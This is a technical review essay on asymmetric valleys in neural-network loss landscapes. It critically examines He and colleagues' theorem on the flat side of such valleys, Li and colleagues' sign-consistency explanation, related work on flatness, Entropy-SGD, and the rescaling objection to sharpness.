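Even a mild departure from symmetry can satisfy c > 2. Suppose the curvature along a line is h and the third derivative is k, both positive. At distance l, the slopes on the two sides are approximately

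hl + ½kl²  and  hl − ½kl²

The first is twice the second at l = 2h/(3k). If the approximation still holds there, the line meets the definition with c above 2 over a short range just beyond it. The ranges in the table are much wider, so the individual measurements are stronger evidence than the general statement.

The search's success rate would be more informative, but He and colleagues write only that it succeeds "with decent probability". One conference reviewer asked for the order of magnitude of this probability, and another objected that it was unclear how often training ends in an asymmetric valley. The published version repeats the phrase without giving a number.

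### Why the choice of random directions matters

In a footnote to the first version, He and colleagues add that a random direction with entries between −1 and 1 is usually not asymmetric. This seriously limits the claim that asymmetry is prevalent. In a network with n weights, directions with only positive entries have one of 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, so they are a tiny share of all directions.

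These directions are also very similar to one another. If the entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, any two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and each has a similarity of about 0.87 with the direction that raises every weight equally. So testing a thousand of them is a little like testing one direction a thousand times. Removing the part they share leaves random directions with entries of both signs, and directions of that kind usually turn out to be symmetrical.

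The search results are thus compatible with each network having only one asymmetric direction, the one that raises all the weights together. The later argument about generalisation, however, adds up gains over several perpendicular asymmetric directions.

However, the footnote does not show that asymmetric directions are few. A loss could be the sum of a million separate valleys, one per weight, each with a slope of 0.2 on one side and 1 on the other. It would then have a million perpendicular asymmetric directions. If every weight moves by the same small amount, up or down at random, about half climb their steep side and the rest their gentle side. Reversing the move swaps the two halves, so the total loss rises at almost the same rate both ways, typically to within about 0.1%. A random direction with mixed signs would therefore look symmetric even though the loss is asymmetric along every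 weight.

A typical random direction is not asymmetric, but we don't know how many independent asymmetric directions a trained network has. Finding out would require testing perpendicular directions, for example by changing one layer or one group of weights at a time.

Another way to choose directions is to use lines between solutions found by training. He et al. measured the ratio along the line from an averaged solution to the point that SGD reached when restarted from it. On CIFAR-10, it was 25 for ResNet-110 and 6 for ResNet-164. These lines are more relevant to weight averaging than random ones, but we can't infer from them how common asymmetry is in general.

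### A later test with other networks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the search with a VGG16 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They used seven types of random or constant direction, three centred on zero and four with a positive average. They scaled each direction to the length of the weight vector, then plotted the error for moves of up to 0.2, 1 or 2 times that length. After each move, they recomputed the averages that batch normalisation stores to match the new weights.

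The three zero-centred types gave symmetrical curves, consistent with the footnote. The other four, including entries spread between 0 and 1, gave almost symmetrical curves, with a slight asymmetry only at the smallest scale. In a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation, all seven types gave symmetrical curves.

The larger scales are a weak test because a change as big as the weights can ruin the network in either direction. Error also levels off near 90%, the rate for guessing among ten equally common classes, so the two sides look alike once both are close to it. The smallest scale is the fairest comparison with He and colleagues. The effect was slight even there, so the original procedure does not reliably produce strong asymmetry in other networks.

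Li and colleagues found a method that works more widely. When they gave each entry of a direction the same sign as the corresponding weight, all seven types became clearly asymmetric, with or without batch normalisation. The method also worked on ResNeXt101, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. At least one asymmetric direction therefore seems easy to find in many image classifiers if we use the trained weights to choose it.

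Li and colleagues trained one VGG16 with batches of 32 images and another with batches of 2,048, then plotted the test error along the line through the two solutions. The curve was nearly symmetrical around the small-batch solution and asymmetric around the large-batch one.

### Transformers and language models

There is little evidence about asymmetric valleys in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Li and colleagues tested a small 12-layer vision transformer on Food101, a collection of food photographs. Matching the signs of the weights again made the curves asymmetric, but less obviously than in the earlier networks. The effect was also weaker in AlexNet, an older non-transformer network, on the same photographs, so the dataset, rather than the transformer design, may be the cause. Li and colleagues studied only image classification and expect the effect mainly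 in networks that combine ReLUs with a softmax output.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 plot the loss of language models along a line, but none reports how the two sides compare. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted the loss of models with 93 million and 170 million weights along a fixed random direction. They found that the valley widened early in training and that smaller batches later in training gave wider valleys. The direction's entries were normally distributed around zero, so the loss along it would probably look symmetrical even if the loss along other directions did not.

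Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, came closer to the necessary measurement. For models with 60 million to 350 million weights, they computed the loss at equal distances on both sides along 100 random directions. But their sharpness score averages the two sides, so it would give a valley with slopes of 0.2 and 1 the same score as a symmetrical valley with slopes of 0.6. Averaging the curves over many directions also tends to remove asymmetry, because each direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite.

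They also moved each weight matrix along its strongest component, the one with the largest singular value. A step of +1 doubles this component and a step of −1 removes it, so there is no obvious reason for the loss to change equally in both directions. The sharpness score again adds the losses from the two steps. Subtracting one from the other would give a first measure of asymmetry in language models without further training.

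For larger models, there is indirect evidence of symmetry along random directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Different random directions gave nearly identical profiles, in which the scores stayed level up to some distance and then collapsed. The opposite of a random direction is also a random direction, so the two sides of a typical line should match too. But the benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, and these scores can stay constant while the loss changes, so the loss could be asymmetric within the level region without affecting them.

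Work on language models often describes the loss surface as a "river valley", which is a different idea. In the model used by *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025), the loss is

c(y) + ½a(y)x²

where y is the position along the river and x is the distance from its middle. This is the valley that Wei and Schwab pictured, but with a single pair of walls and a floor whose height c(y) can change. At any fixed y the two walls are mirror images, so evidence for a river valley is not evidence for an asymmetric one.

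## What makes a valley asymmetric?

In image classifiers, the loss usually rises more slowly when the weights grow than when they shrink and change sign. A direction whose entries have the same signs as the weights therefore has a flat side, where the weights grow, and a sharp side, where they shrink. Haowei He and colleagues at first suspected that batch normalisation caused the asymmetry. Li and colleagues later traced it to this match in signs, which also explains much of the evidence that had implicated batch normalisation.

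### Batch normalisation as the first suspect

Batch normalisation has one scale and one offset for each channel (one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces). These scales and offsets make up only 1.41% of the parameters in ResNet-110.

He et al. took a trained ResNet-110 and drew two random directions, one that changed only the batch-normalisation parameters and one that changed only the rest. On CIFAR-10, the loss along the first direction was flat on one side and steep on the other, while along the second it was steep on both sides. ResNet-164 and DenseNet-100 gave similar results. Weight averaging also helped more on batch-normalisation parameters than on an equal number of other parameters.

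He et al. called this evidence "still quite preliminary". In the conference version, they moved it to an appendix and dropped it from the abstract. The comparison shows which parameters have asymmetric directions, but it doesn't separate the effect of normalisation from the effect of its parameters' values. Batch normalisation isn't necessary for an asymmetric valley, since the small network with output ab has one without it.

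### Matching the signs

When Li and colleagues repeated the search, directions with a positive average gave slight asymmetry only with batch normalisation, which suggested that the batch normalisation scales were the cause. They explain that the scales start at one and are all positive after training, while the other weights are spread around zero. A direction with only positive entries therefore matches the sign of every scale, but of only about half the other weights.

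This suggested a more general test. Li and colleagues returned to their seven types of direction, whose entries they had drawn in these ways:

- from a normal distribution centred on 0, or on 1
- evenly between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1
- from the values −1, 0 and 1, or from 0 and 1
- as the constant 1

When they gave each entry the sign of the corresponding weight, all seven curves became clearly asymmetric, and each was flat on the side where the weights grew.

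The seven matched directions have the same sign in each entry and differ only in the entries' sizes. Any two therefore have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.56 to 0.87, so the seven are not independent confirmations.

Li and colleagues also ran a more informative, graded version of the test. They started with a direction whose entries were normally distributed and forced a share r of them to match the signs of the weights. About half of the remaining entries match by chance, so the sign consistency is (1 + r)/2, from 50% to 100%. As r rose, the average error fell steadily on the side where the matching weights grew and rose on the other side. The same happened with a ResNet20 trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

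They also tried six special directions on the VGG16. Four gave asymmetric curves: the trained weights, their signs, their signs after subtracting the mean of each parameter group, and the initial weights. The initial weights did so only because of batch normalisation, whose scales all start positive. In the VGG11 without batch normalisation, they gave a symmetrical curve.

The other two directions fit the explanation less well. One has an entry of 1 for every positive weight and 0 for every other weight, and the other follows the same rule after subtracting the group means. Both gave symmetrical curves. Li and colleagues point out that these directions match the signs of only the positive weights. But no entry of the first direction has the opposite sign to its weight, so enlarging half of the weights should still raise the loss less than shrinking them.

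One possible reason is that this direction is an equal mixture of the weights' signs and the constant 1. Adding a constant to every weight adds the same signal to every unit in a layer, which could raise the loss so much both ways along the direction that it hides the asymmetry. If so, sign consistency is a useful predictor, but other properties of a direction also matter.

Li and colleagues also repeated the test on ResNeXt101, the classifier pretrained on ImageNet, changing one group of parameters at a time. With matched signs, the loss and error curves were both asymmetric for the final classification layer, the convolutional weights and the batch-normalisation parameters. These three groups don't overlap, so the directions are perpendicular. A trained classifier can therefore have at least three independent asymmetric directions, which the original search could not establish.

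### Starting the scales on both sides of zero

If positive scales produce the asymmetry along positive directions, a network with scales of both signs should not have it. Li and colleagues trained three VGG16 networks that differed only in the starting values of the scales, then plotted the error along a direction with entries of 0 or 1.

| Starting scales | Scales after training | Curve |
|---|---|---|
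| All equal to 1 | All positive, around 0.2 in the layer shown | Clearly asymmetric |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Positive | Clearly asymmetric |
| Normally distributed around 0 | Spread evenly around 0 | Almost perfectly symmetrical |

Li and colleagues found the same pattern for ResNet20 on SVHN and CIFAR-100. All of these networks use batch normalisation, so it is the signs of the batch normalisation scales that make a positive direction asymmetric, not the presence of batch normalisation alone.

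He and colleagues' comparison makes sense if they drew their batch-normalisation directions with positive entries, as in their main search. Such a direction matches the sign of every scale parameter, while a positive direction through the other weights matches the signs of only about half of them, so the valley should look symmetrical along it.

Counting signs still cannot explain the original search, which changed all the parameters at once. Scales are about half of the 1.41%, so a positive direction through a whole ResNet-110 has a sign consistency of only about 50.4%. An excess this small over 50% would hardly show in the graded test. A scale must therefore matter much more than an ordinary weight, which is plausible because a scale multiplies a whole channel.

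Sign consistency also has weaker support as an explanation of the original short-range measurements than of what happens over long distances. The direction that He and colleagues measured in ResNet-110 changes each parameter by less than 0.002 on average. If the scales were around 0.2, as in the VGG16 layer, a change that size would be about 1%, far too small to bring them near zero. Some scales may be much smaller, or the other parameters may contribute, but neither study settles this.

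### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

Li and colleagues also trained the VGG16 with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.003, batches of 32 and 2,048 images, and weight decay of 0.001 and 0.00001. Changing these settings made the valley wider or narrower, but the curves along normally distributed directions stayed symmetrical.

That is weak evidence that the settings have no effect on symmetry, because such directions look symmetrical in almost any network. The curves with matched signs are a better test, and they were asymmetric under every setting. They also partly answer a question from a reviewer of the paper by He and colleagues, who asked what would happen with a penalty on the size of the weights. Weight decay acts much like such a penalty, and changing it by a factor of 100 did not remove the asymmetry.

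The settings do matter along the line between two solutions, where only the large-batch VGG16 had a clearly asymmetric curve. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sizes of the weights. Small batches mean more steps per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often.

A rough calculation shows how the size of the weights affects sign consistency. Suppose two solutions have unrelated weights, spread evenly around zero. The direction from one to the other is the difference between their weights. If the weights are about the same size, this difference has the same sign as the destination's weight in about 75% of entries, and as the starting point's weight in about 25%. If the destination's weights are much larger, they determine nearly all the signs, and the shares approach 100% and 50%. These values predict a symmetrical curve around the small-batch solution, where sign consistency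 is near 50%, and an asymmetric one around the large-batch solution, where it is near 100%, with the flat side pointing away from the small-batch solution. Li and colleagues observed this pattern.

### Why growing costs less than shrinking

A curve can be lopsided because it starts off-centre, with the surface already sloping at the trained weights. Li and colleagues ruled this out by finding that the vector of weight signs was almost perpendicular to the gradient, and that moving along it did not reduce the error. The asymmetry must therefore come from the shape of the surface further from the trained weights. They explain this with arguments based on ReLU units and the softmax function, but give no formal proof.

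One neuron is enough to show both. Take a ReLU unit with one weight w and an input of 1, so that its output is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. This output is the score for class A, and the score for class B is always 0. Suppose that 19 out of 20 training examples belong to class A. For positive w, the cross-entropy loss is

L(w) = 0.95 log(1 + e⁻ʷ) + 0.05 log(1 + eʷ)

The minimum is at w = log 19, or about 2.94, where the network gives class A a probability of 0.95 and the loss is 0.199. Doubling the weight raises the loss to 0.297. Moving the same distance in the other direction, to zero, raises the loss to 0.693, an increase about five times as large.

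On the growing side, the network still classifies 19 out of 20 examples correctly. It becomes more confident in its wrong answer on the remaining one, but that is only a twentieth of the data, so the slope never exceeds 0.05. On the shrinking side, the network loses its ability to identify the other 19, and the slope reaches 0.45 just before zero. Below zero, the unit is off for all these examples and the gradient is zero. An input of −1, which left the unit off above zero, would turn it on here.

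Real units have many weights, and the matched direction changes them by amounts that are not proportional to their size. Li and colleagues argue that growing the weights in this way still tends to keep a unit active. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is a combination of the inputs it has received, so after training the weights should resemble those inputs. They model this as

w = 0.1h + δ

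where h is an input with 512 entries and δ is random noise, both normally distributed. The unit is active if w·h is positive. Moving the weights to w + λ sign(w) raises the average of this product if λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. At λ = 0 the unit is active in about 99% of cases, at λ = 1 in about 98%, and at λ = −1 in only about 76%. Growing the weights hardly affects which units are on, while shrinking them switches many off.

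Li and colleagues moved the weights of a ResNet20 trained on SVHN and checked which hidden units stayed on or off. At every distance they tried, more units kept their original state after a positive move than after a negative one. This matters for classification because setting some activations to zero can change the ranking of the classes, which multiplying them all by the same positive number does not do.

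The softmax argument concerns the last layer. If h is the input to this layer and p_c is the probability of class c, the trace of the Hessian for the layer's weights (the sum of its eigenvalues) is

‖h‖² Σ p_c(1 − p_c)

Moving the weights away from zero tends to raise the correct class's score, which pushes its probability p towards 1 and the other classes' probabilities towards 0. The curvature depends on the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes. With two classes, this sum is 0.18 at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but only about 0.02 at 0.99 and 0.01. Curvature therefore falls on the side where the weights grow, a third-derivative effect that makes the valley's two sides differ.

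Li and colleagues tested this with a softmax classifier trained on 1,797 small images of digits. With matched signs, its loss and error were asymmetric, and the trace was smaller on the positive side. The model has no hidden layer, so ReLUs and batch normalisation cannot have caused the asymmetry.

A small trace does not guarantee a small loss, though. When a network becomes confident in the wrong class, the probabilities also approach 0 and 1, but the loss rises almost linearly, with little curvature. The argument therefore works best for a network that already classifies nearly all its examples correctly.

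Which side is steeper also depends on the loss function. In the network with output ab, the direction that raises both weights from a = b = 1 matches their signs, but under squared error the loss rises faster in that direction than in the opposite one. This is because squared error is the same for outputs that are too large or too small by the same amount, and ab changes faster when both weights grow than when both shrink.

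### A property of the minimum or of the direction?

Li and colleagues obtained both symmetric and asymmetric curves from the same trained VGG16 by changing only the direction. In the test with different starting scales, they kept the type of direction and changed the network, and the symmetry changed too. So the shape of a curve depends on how the direction is oriented relative to the weights.

The surface itself can still be asymmetric whichever line we plot. We can see this by reversing the signs of all the weights that feed one batch-normalised channel. The standardised activation also changes sign, so reversing the sign of the scale restores the original output. Making both changes in half of the channels leaves the network's function unchanged but makes half of its scales negative.

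This change is a mirror reflection in weight space. It moves the valley without altering its shape, so every asymmetric direction has an equally asymmetric mirror image. But a direction with only positive entries now matches the signs of only half the scales, and the curve along it may look symmetrical. The VGG16 whose scales started on both sides of zero is similar. Its symmetrical curve doesn't rule out asymmetric directions in its valley, and matching the direction's signs to those of the scales would probably reveal some.

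The asymmetry is therefore a property of the surface around the minimum, but a plot can miss it if the direction is chosen without regard to the weights. Its presence is a poor way to tell minima apart, since every classifier that Li and colleagues tested showed at least some asymmetry when the direction's signs matched those of the weights. Comparing its strength along corresponding directions would be more informative.

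The length of the move also matters. Suppose that a network's weights follow a single normal distribution centred on zero, and we move all of them by the same amount towards zero. A move of 0.2 times the length of the weight vector reverses the signs of about 16% of the weights, and a move equal to the full length reverses about 68%. Li and colleagues' wider plots therefore compare a network with enlarged weights to one in which most weights have changed sign. We can learn little from them about the much smaller moves SGD makes late in training.

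### Matching signs in merged models

Li and colleagues also apply sign consistency to model merging, which averages the weights of separately trained networks. They split a dataset in two and trained one network on each half. Two VGG16 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 merged badly. Two ResNet18 networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights to classify flowers merged into one that did better than either. More than 95% of the weights in these two networks had matching signs. However, such networks also stay close together in other ways, so the matching signs may not be why they merge well.

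A more direct test comes from federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a network on their own data and a server repeatedly averages the copies. Li and colleagues added a penalty that discourages each copy from changing the signs of its weights. Across six settings on two image datasets, this raised test accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points over plain averaging. They tried three strengths of the penalty and reported the best, which may exaggerate the smaller gains. The penalty also limits how far the weights can move, so preserving their signs may not account for all of the improvement.

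## Why might a point on the flat side generalise better?

A point on the flat side can generalise better than the training minimum if the population loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly to one side. When we don't know the direction of the shift, it is safer to choose a point slightly towards the flat side, because missing the population minimum on the sharp side raises the population loss more than missing it by the same distance on the flat side. He et al. prove a theorem of this kind. Their proof works once a misprint is corrected, but the shifts they measured seem too small to satisfy the theorem's conditions. With two exceptions, the best-known objections to flatness don't affect this argument, because they concern comparisons between different minima.

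### The shift assumption

The training set is a sample, so the training loss differs from the population loss. A standard argument for flat minima treats this difference as a sideways shift. If the training loss is ½hx² and the population loss is the same curve moved by δ, then the population loss at the training minimum is ½hδ² above its lowest value. The same shift therefore raises the loss less when the curvature h is lower.

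He and colleagues turn the picture into a formal assumption. Let L be the training loss and P the population loss, raised or lowered so that the two have the same lowest value. This vertical adjustment has no effect on which weights are best. For a shift δ, the mismatch ξ is the largest value of

|P(w + v + δ) − L(w + v)|

where w is the training minimum and v is any change up to a chosen length. If ξ is zero, P is an exact local copy of L, moved by δ. The assumption is that ξ is small for some shift whose component along each direction has a fixed size δ̄ and an unknown sign, positive or negative with equal probability.

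### An example with straight walls

Take the valley whose loss rises by 0.2 per unit to the right of the bottom and by 1 per unit to the left, and let the shift be +1 or −1. If the valley has moved right, the training minimum at w = 0 is one unit up the sharp side of the population loss, where the loss is 1. If the valley has moved left, w = 0 is one unit up the flat side, where the loss is 0.2. The expected population loss is therefore 0.6. For any w between −1 and 1 it is

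½(1 − w) + ½ · 0.2(1 + w) = 0.6 − 0.4w

The expected loss falls from 0.6 at the training minimum to 0.2 at w = 1, even though the training loss is 0.2 higher there. Beyond w = 1, both possible valleys rise to the right, so the expected loss rises too.

The two signs don't have to be equally likely. If the valley moves towards the flat side with probability q, a small step towards that side helps whenever q is above 1/(1 + c), where c is the ratio of the steep slope to the flat one. Here c is 5, so q only has to exceed 1/6.

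A reviewer of the paper by He and colleagues asked how a biased solution in an asymmetric valley compares with an unbiased one in a symmetric valley. The expected loss at the bottom of a symmetric valley is 0.2 if both slopes are 0.2, the same as at the best point of the asymmetric valley, and 0.6 if both slopes are 0.6. Asymmetry is therefore not an advantage in itself, and the argument is only useful for comparing points within one valley.

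In a smooth valley the flat side is also better, but small shifts give very small gains. If the bottom has curvature h and third derivative k, the expected population loss is lowest near

w = −kδ̄²/(2h)

which is on the flat side, and the gain over the training minimum is about k²δ̄⁴/(8h). Halving the shift makes the gain 16 times smaller. In the small network with output ab, suppose the shift adds or subtracts 0.1 from both weights. The best point then lowers the expected loss by only about 2%. With a shift of 0.5, the best point lowers it from 0.53 to 0.25.

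### The theorem and its proof

In one dimension, the theorem starts from an asymmetric direction, with slopes below p on the flat side and above cp on the sharp side at distances between ζ and r. We move a distance l towards the flat side. If

4ξ/((c − 1)p) < l ≤ min(r − δ̄, δ̄ − ζ)

then the expected population loss falls by at least

(c − 1)pl/2 − 2ξ

and this quantity is positive.

To prove this, suppose first that ξ is zero. If the valley has shifted towards the flat side, the training minimum is at distance δ̄ up the sharp side of the population loss. The move reduces this distance to δ̄ − l, which is still at least ζ, so the slope exceeds cp throughout and the loss falls by more than cpl. If the valley has shifted the other way, the move climbs the flat side from distance δ̄ to δ̄ + l, which is still within r, so the loss rises by less than pl. Averaged over the two cases, the loss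 falls by at least (c − 1)pl/2. If ξ is not zero, the expected loss at the start and at the end of the move can each be wrong by up to ξ, which reduces the guaranteed fall by at most 2ξ.

Both versions of the paper print "max" where the upper limit on l needs "min". The proof uses both limits, one for each case.

With several perpendicular asymmetric directions, the guaranteed gains add up, but each direction must stay asymmetric at nearby points, out to the combined length of the shift and the move. As written, the assumption also requires a shift of at least ζ in every dimension of weight space. For a ResNet-110 with 1.7 million weights and a ζ of 1.2, the shift would be more than 1,500 units long, whereas He and colleagues checked that an asymmetric direction stays asymmetric up to a distance of 25. The proof uses the lower limit only along the asymmetric directions, so a weaker assumption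 would be enough.

### Whether the measured shifts are large enough

To test the shift assumption, He and colleagues took a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 and used the test loss in place of the population loss. They chose a random asymmetric direction, plotted both losses from −3 to 3 along it, and slid the test curve sideways to match the training curve. A shift of 0.4 cut the largest gap between the curves from 0.223 to 0.0335.

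They report two more shifts along asymmetric directions. The last column of the table gives their published ζ for the asymmetric direction of the same network and dataset.

| Network | Dataset | Shift | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.0335 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.0699 | 2.0 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.439 | 0.119 | 2.5 |

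The theorem needs a shift larger than ζ, because otherwise no positive l is below δ̄ − ζ. All three shifts are less than half of ζ. The conference version has a ResNet-110 direction with a ζ of 0.6, which is still larger than the shift of 0.4. He and colleagues point out there that ζ cannot exceed the shift, but they don't compare the two numbers. The misprinted "max" hides the problem because it makes the theorem appear to allow a move of up to 2.1 for the ResNet-110.

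The shifts and ζ may have been measured along different directions, so some direction could meet the condition. For the ResNet-110, such a direction would need clearly different slopes on its two sides within 0.4 of the minimum.

The remaining mismatch is a second obstacle because it sets a lower limit on l. With the published slopes, l would have to exceed 0.10 for the ResNet-110, 0.93 for the ResNet-164 and 19 for the DenseNet-100. For the last two networks, this limit is larger than the shift, so the theorem would not apply even if ζ were zero.

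The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so none of this shows that the flat side is worse. In a smooth valley, even a small shift favours the flat side. But the theorem does not guarantee a gain for these published directions, and the real gain could be very small.

The signs of the shifts are also untested. Each measurement gives the shift for only one training set, and we would need many from the same source to find out how often the valley moves in each direction.

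### A tilt instead of a shift

The population loss could differ from the training loss in other ways. Suppose that

P(w) = L(w) + sw

where the slope s is as likely to be positive as negative. In a smooth valley, this tilt also moves the bottom to one side. But the average of P over the two signs is L itself, so the training minimum is the best choice however asymmetric the valley is.

In the one-neuron classifier from the previous section, the valley is strongly asymmetric, but moving to its flat side raises the expected population loss. For positive w, the loss is log(1 + eʷ) − qw, where q is the share of examples in class A. The training set has q = 0.95. Suppose the true share is equally likely to be 0.93 or 0.97. In each case the population loss is the training loss plus a straight line, and the two lines cancel on average, so the best weight is still the training minimum, log 19.

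The case for the flat side therefore depends on sampling errors moving the valley's walls sideways. The ResNet-110 measurement supports this, because a single shift brought the two curves close together over the whole range, including the walls. However, He and colleagues compared only shifts of different sizes, so we can't tell whether a tilt would have fitted equally well.

### Two batch sizes in one basin

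Networks trained with small batches often generalise better than those trained with large ones. Nitish Keskar and co-workers argued that this happens because large batches lead SGD to sharp minima and small batches lead it to flat ones. Haowei He and colleagues propose that the solutions found with large and small batches can instead be different points in the same valley.

They trained a PreResNet-164, a variant of ResNet-164, on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images, then continued training for 80 epochs with batches of 32. The second solution had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. The loss had no bump along the line between the two, so both solutions lie in the same basin.

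In plots of the loss along random directions, the small-batch solution still looked like the wider minimum. The valley with straight walls produces the same illusion. From its bottom, a step of one unit to the right or left raises the loss by 0.6 on average. From w = 1, the same two steps lead to losses of 0.4 and 0, so the average stays at 0.2. A plot of average loss against distance would make w = 1 look much flatter than the bottom, although both points are in the same valley.

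The experiment is good evidence that test accuracy can differ within a basin, but weaker evidence that the flat side was the reason. The second solution had 80 more epochs of training, and He and colleagues don't report a control run that continued with batches of 128. We can also infer little from this result about networks trained separately with large and small batches, the case Keskar's explanation was meant for, because a run that starts at the end of another is likely to stay in the same basin.

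### Scoring a point by the loss around it

In the theorem, the expected population loss at w is the average of the training loss at two points, one on each side of w. It therefore depends on the loss around w, as do many definitions of flatness. Another reviewer of the paper by He and colleagues raised this similarity, objecting that flatness typically seems to include asymmetric valleys.

Whether the objection holds depends on how flatness is defined, and Josz (2025) notes in *On the geometry of flat minima* that there is no agreed definition. Josz criticises the largest Hessian eigenvalue because it leaves out higher-order changes. For example, the function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ has minima all along the line x₂ = 0, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 at each of them, even though the fourth-order term makes the function rise most slowly around the origin. Josz instead measures the largest change in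 the function near a point. By that measure, or by the average loss nearby, a point on the flat side of an asymmetric valley is flatter than the bottom, so the reviewer is right and the theorem is a flatness argument applied to points within one valley. The theorem is not a flatness argument if flatness is defined by the Hessian at the minimum, because that Hessian contains no information about asymmetry.

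### Entropy-SGD

One early optimiser was built around a score of this kind. Chaudhari and colleagues designed Entropy-SGD in 2016 to seek out wide regions of low loss, after finding that most Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks are close to zero. It maximises a quantity called local entropy:

F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − ½γ|w − w′|²) dw′

The integral runs over every setting w′ of the weights. Settings with low loss add the most to it, and the term with γ limits the contribution to settings near w. F is therefore large when a wide region of low loss surrounds w. A larger γ shrinks the neighbourhood of w that contributes.

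The gradient of −F is γ(w − m), where m is the average of w′, weighted by the exponential in the integral. Computing m exactly is impractical, so each update estimates it with an inner loop:

1. Copy the current weights w, and move the copy by 5 to 20 steps of Langevin dynamics. These are SGD steps with a little added noise and a pull back towards w.
2. Keep a running average μ of the copy's positions, with more weight on recent ones.
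3. Move the real weights towards the average: w → w − ηγ(w − μ).

In practice, Chaudhari and colleagues left γ out of the last step and started most runs with η = 1. With η = 1 and no momentum, this step replaces w with μ, so the optimiser repeatedly takes a short noisy SGD path and moves to its average. They note that this resembles older methods that average the weights along an SGD run.

Local entropy also favours the flat side. In the valley with slopes of 0.2 and 1, the local entropy F is highest about 0.095 units up the flat side when γ is 100. This valley is convex, so the result contradicts the paper's remark that local entropy does not move the minimum of a convex loss.

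The results were modest. The table gives test error for the three image classifiers and perplexity for the two text models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The epoch counts include the inner loop's passes through the data.

| Network | Dataset | Entropy-SGD | SGD or Adam | Epochs, Entropy-SGD | Epochs, SGD or Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.37% | 1.39% | 120 | 66 |
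| LeNet | MNIST | 0.50% | 0.51% | 80 | 100 |
| All-CNN | CIFAR-10 | 7.81% | 7.71% | 160 | 180 |
| Word-level LSTM | Penn Tree Bank | 77.7 | 78.6 | 25 | 55 |
| Character-level LSTM | *War and Peace* | 1.217 | 1.226 | 25 | 40 |

The differences in image classification are within the variation between runs. The text models improved slightly and needed about half as many epochs. Entropy-SGD also reached a lower training loss than the ordinary optimisers. In the argument by He and colleagues, the point that generalises better has a higher training loss than the minimum, so these experiments don't show the trade-off their theorem describes and are better evidence of faster training.

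Chaudhari and colleagues also derive a bound on generalisation that favours Entropy-SGD. For this, they assume that the Hessian has no eigenvalues near zero, which they concede is unrealistic.

### The rescaling objection

The most influential objection to flatness comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It relies on the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks: multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues examine what such rescaling does to three definitions of flatness:

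- **The volume of the connected region where the loss stays within ε of the minimum.** Rescaling turns any small patch of this region into endless further patches with the same losses. The volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima are equally flat.
- **The size of the Hessian, such as its largest eigenvalue.** Rescaling divides second derivatives in the first layer by α² and multiplies those in the second layer by α². A very small or very large α can therefore make the largest eigenvalue as large as we like.
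- **The largest rise in loss within a distance ε.** For small ε this is roughly proportional to the largest eigenvalue, so rescaling changes it too.

Granziol (2020) replies to this objection in *Flatness is a False Friend* that the same rescaling can give a non-zero gradient almost any size and change its direction. Gradient descent works well anyway, because nobody rescales the weights like this during training. The objection shows that sharpness alone cannot determine generalisation, but sharpness could still be informative about networks trained in the same way.

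The objection does not apply to comparing two points in one basin. If we rescale both points with the same α, each keeps its training loss and its population loss, so the better one stays better. Rescaling also preserves the gain that the theorem guarantees. If it makes the line between the points ten times longer, for example, then l, δ̄, ζ and r along that line are ten times larger and the slopes are ten times smaller, so the ratio c and the product pl stay the same.

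More general changes of coordinates do affect this argument, and Dinh et al. note that they can alter the geometry drastically. In the valley with straight walls, if we measure distance on the flat side in units five times as long, the loss rises by 1 per unit on both sides. If the valley is equally likely to move one new unit either way, every point between −1 and 1 has the same expected loss, so there is no reason to prefer the flat side. The theorem therefore needs the shift to be symmetric in the ordinary weights. He et al. assume this without explaining why the shift should be symmetric in the weights rather than under some other measure of distance.

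### Sharper solutions that generalise better

Granziol defends sharpness against the rescaling objection but argues that it fails to predict generalisation in practice. Confident predictions lower the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which limits confidence and should therefore produce sharper solutions. Yet weight decay usually improves generalisation.

Experiments support this. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised validation accuracy from 75.2% to 80.6% and the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1.7 to 40. Stronger weight decay also increased both accuracy and the largest eigenvalue in logistic regression on MNIST, even though its convex loss surface has only one valley.

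A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD reached a validation accuracy of 73.5%, with a largest eigenvalue of 10.1. Trained with Gadam, a version of Adam that averages the weights along the training path, it reached 75.8%, with a largest eigenvalue of 387.8. The two runs also differed in learning rate and weight decay, so we can't attribute the difference in accuracy or sharpness to averaging. But the solution that generalised better was nearly 40 times as sharp, which is strong evidence against using the largest eigenvalue to compare minima.

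These comparisons don't contradict the theorem, because they are between separately trained networks and the theorem is not about eigenvalues. The effect of weight decay is harder to reconcile with a general preference for the flat side. Li and colleagues found that the flat side is usually the one where the weights grow. Weight decay pulls the weights towards the sharp side, yet it improves generalisation.

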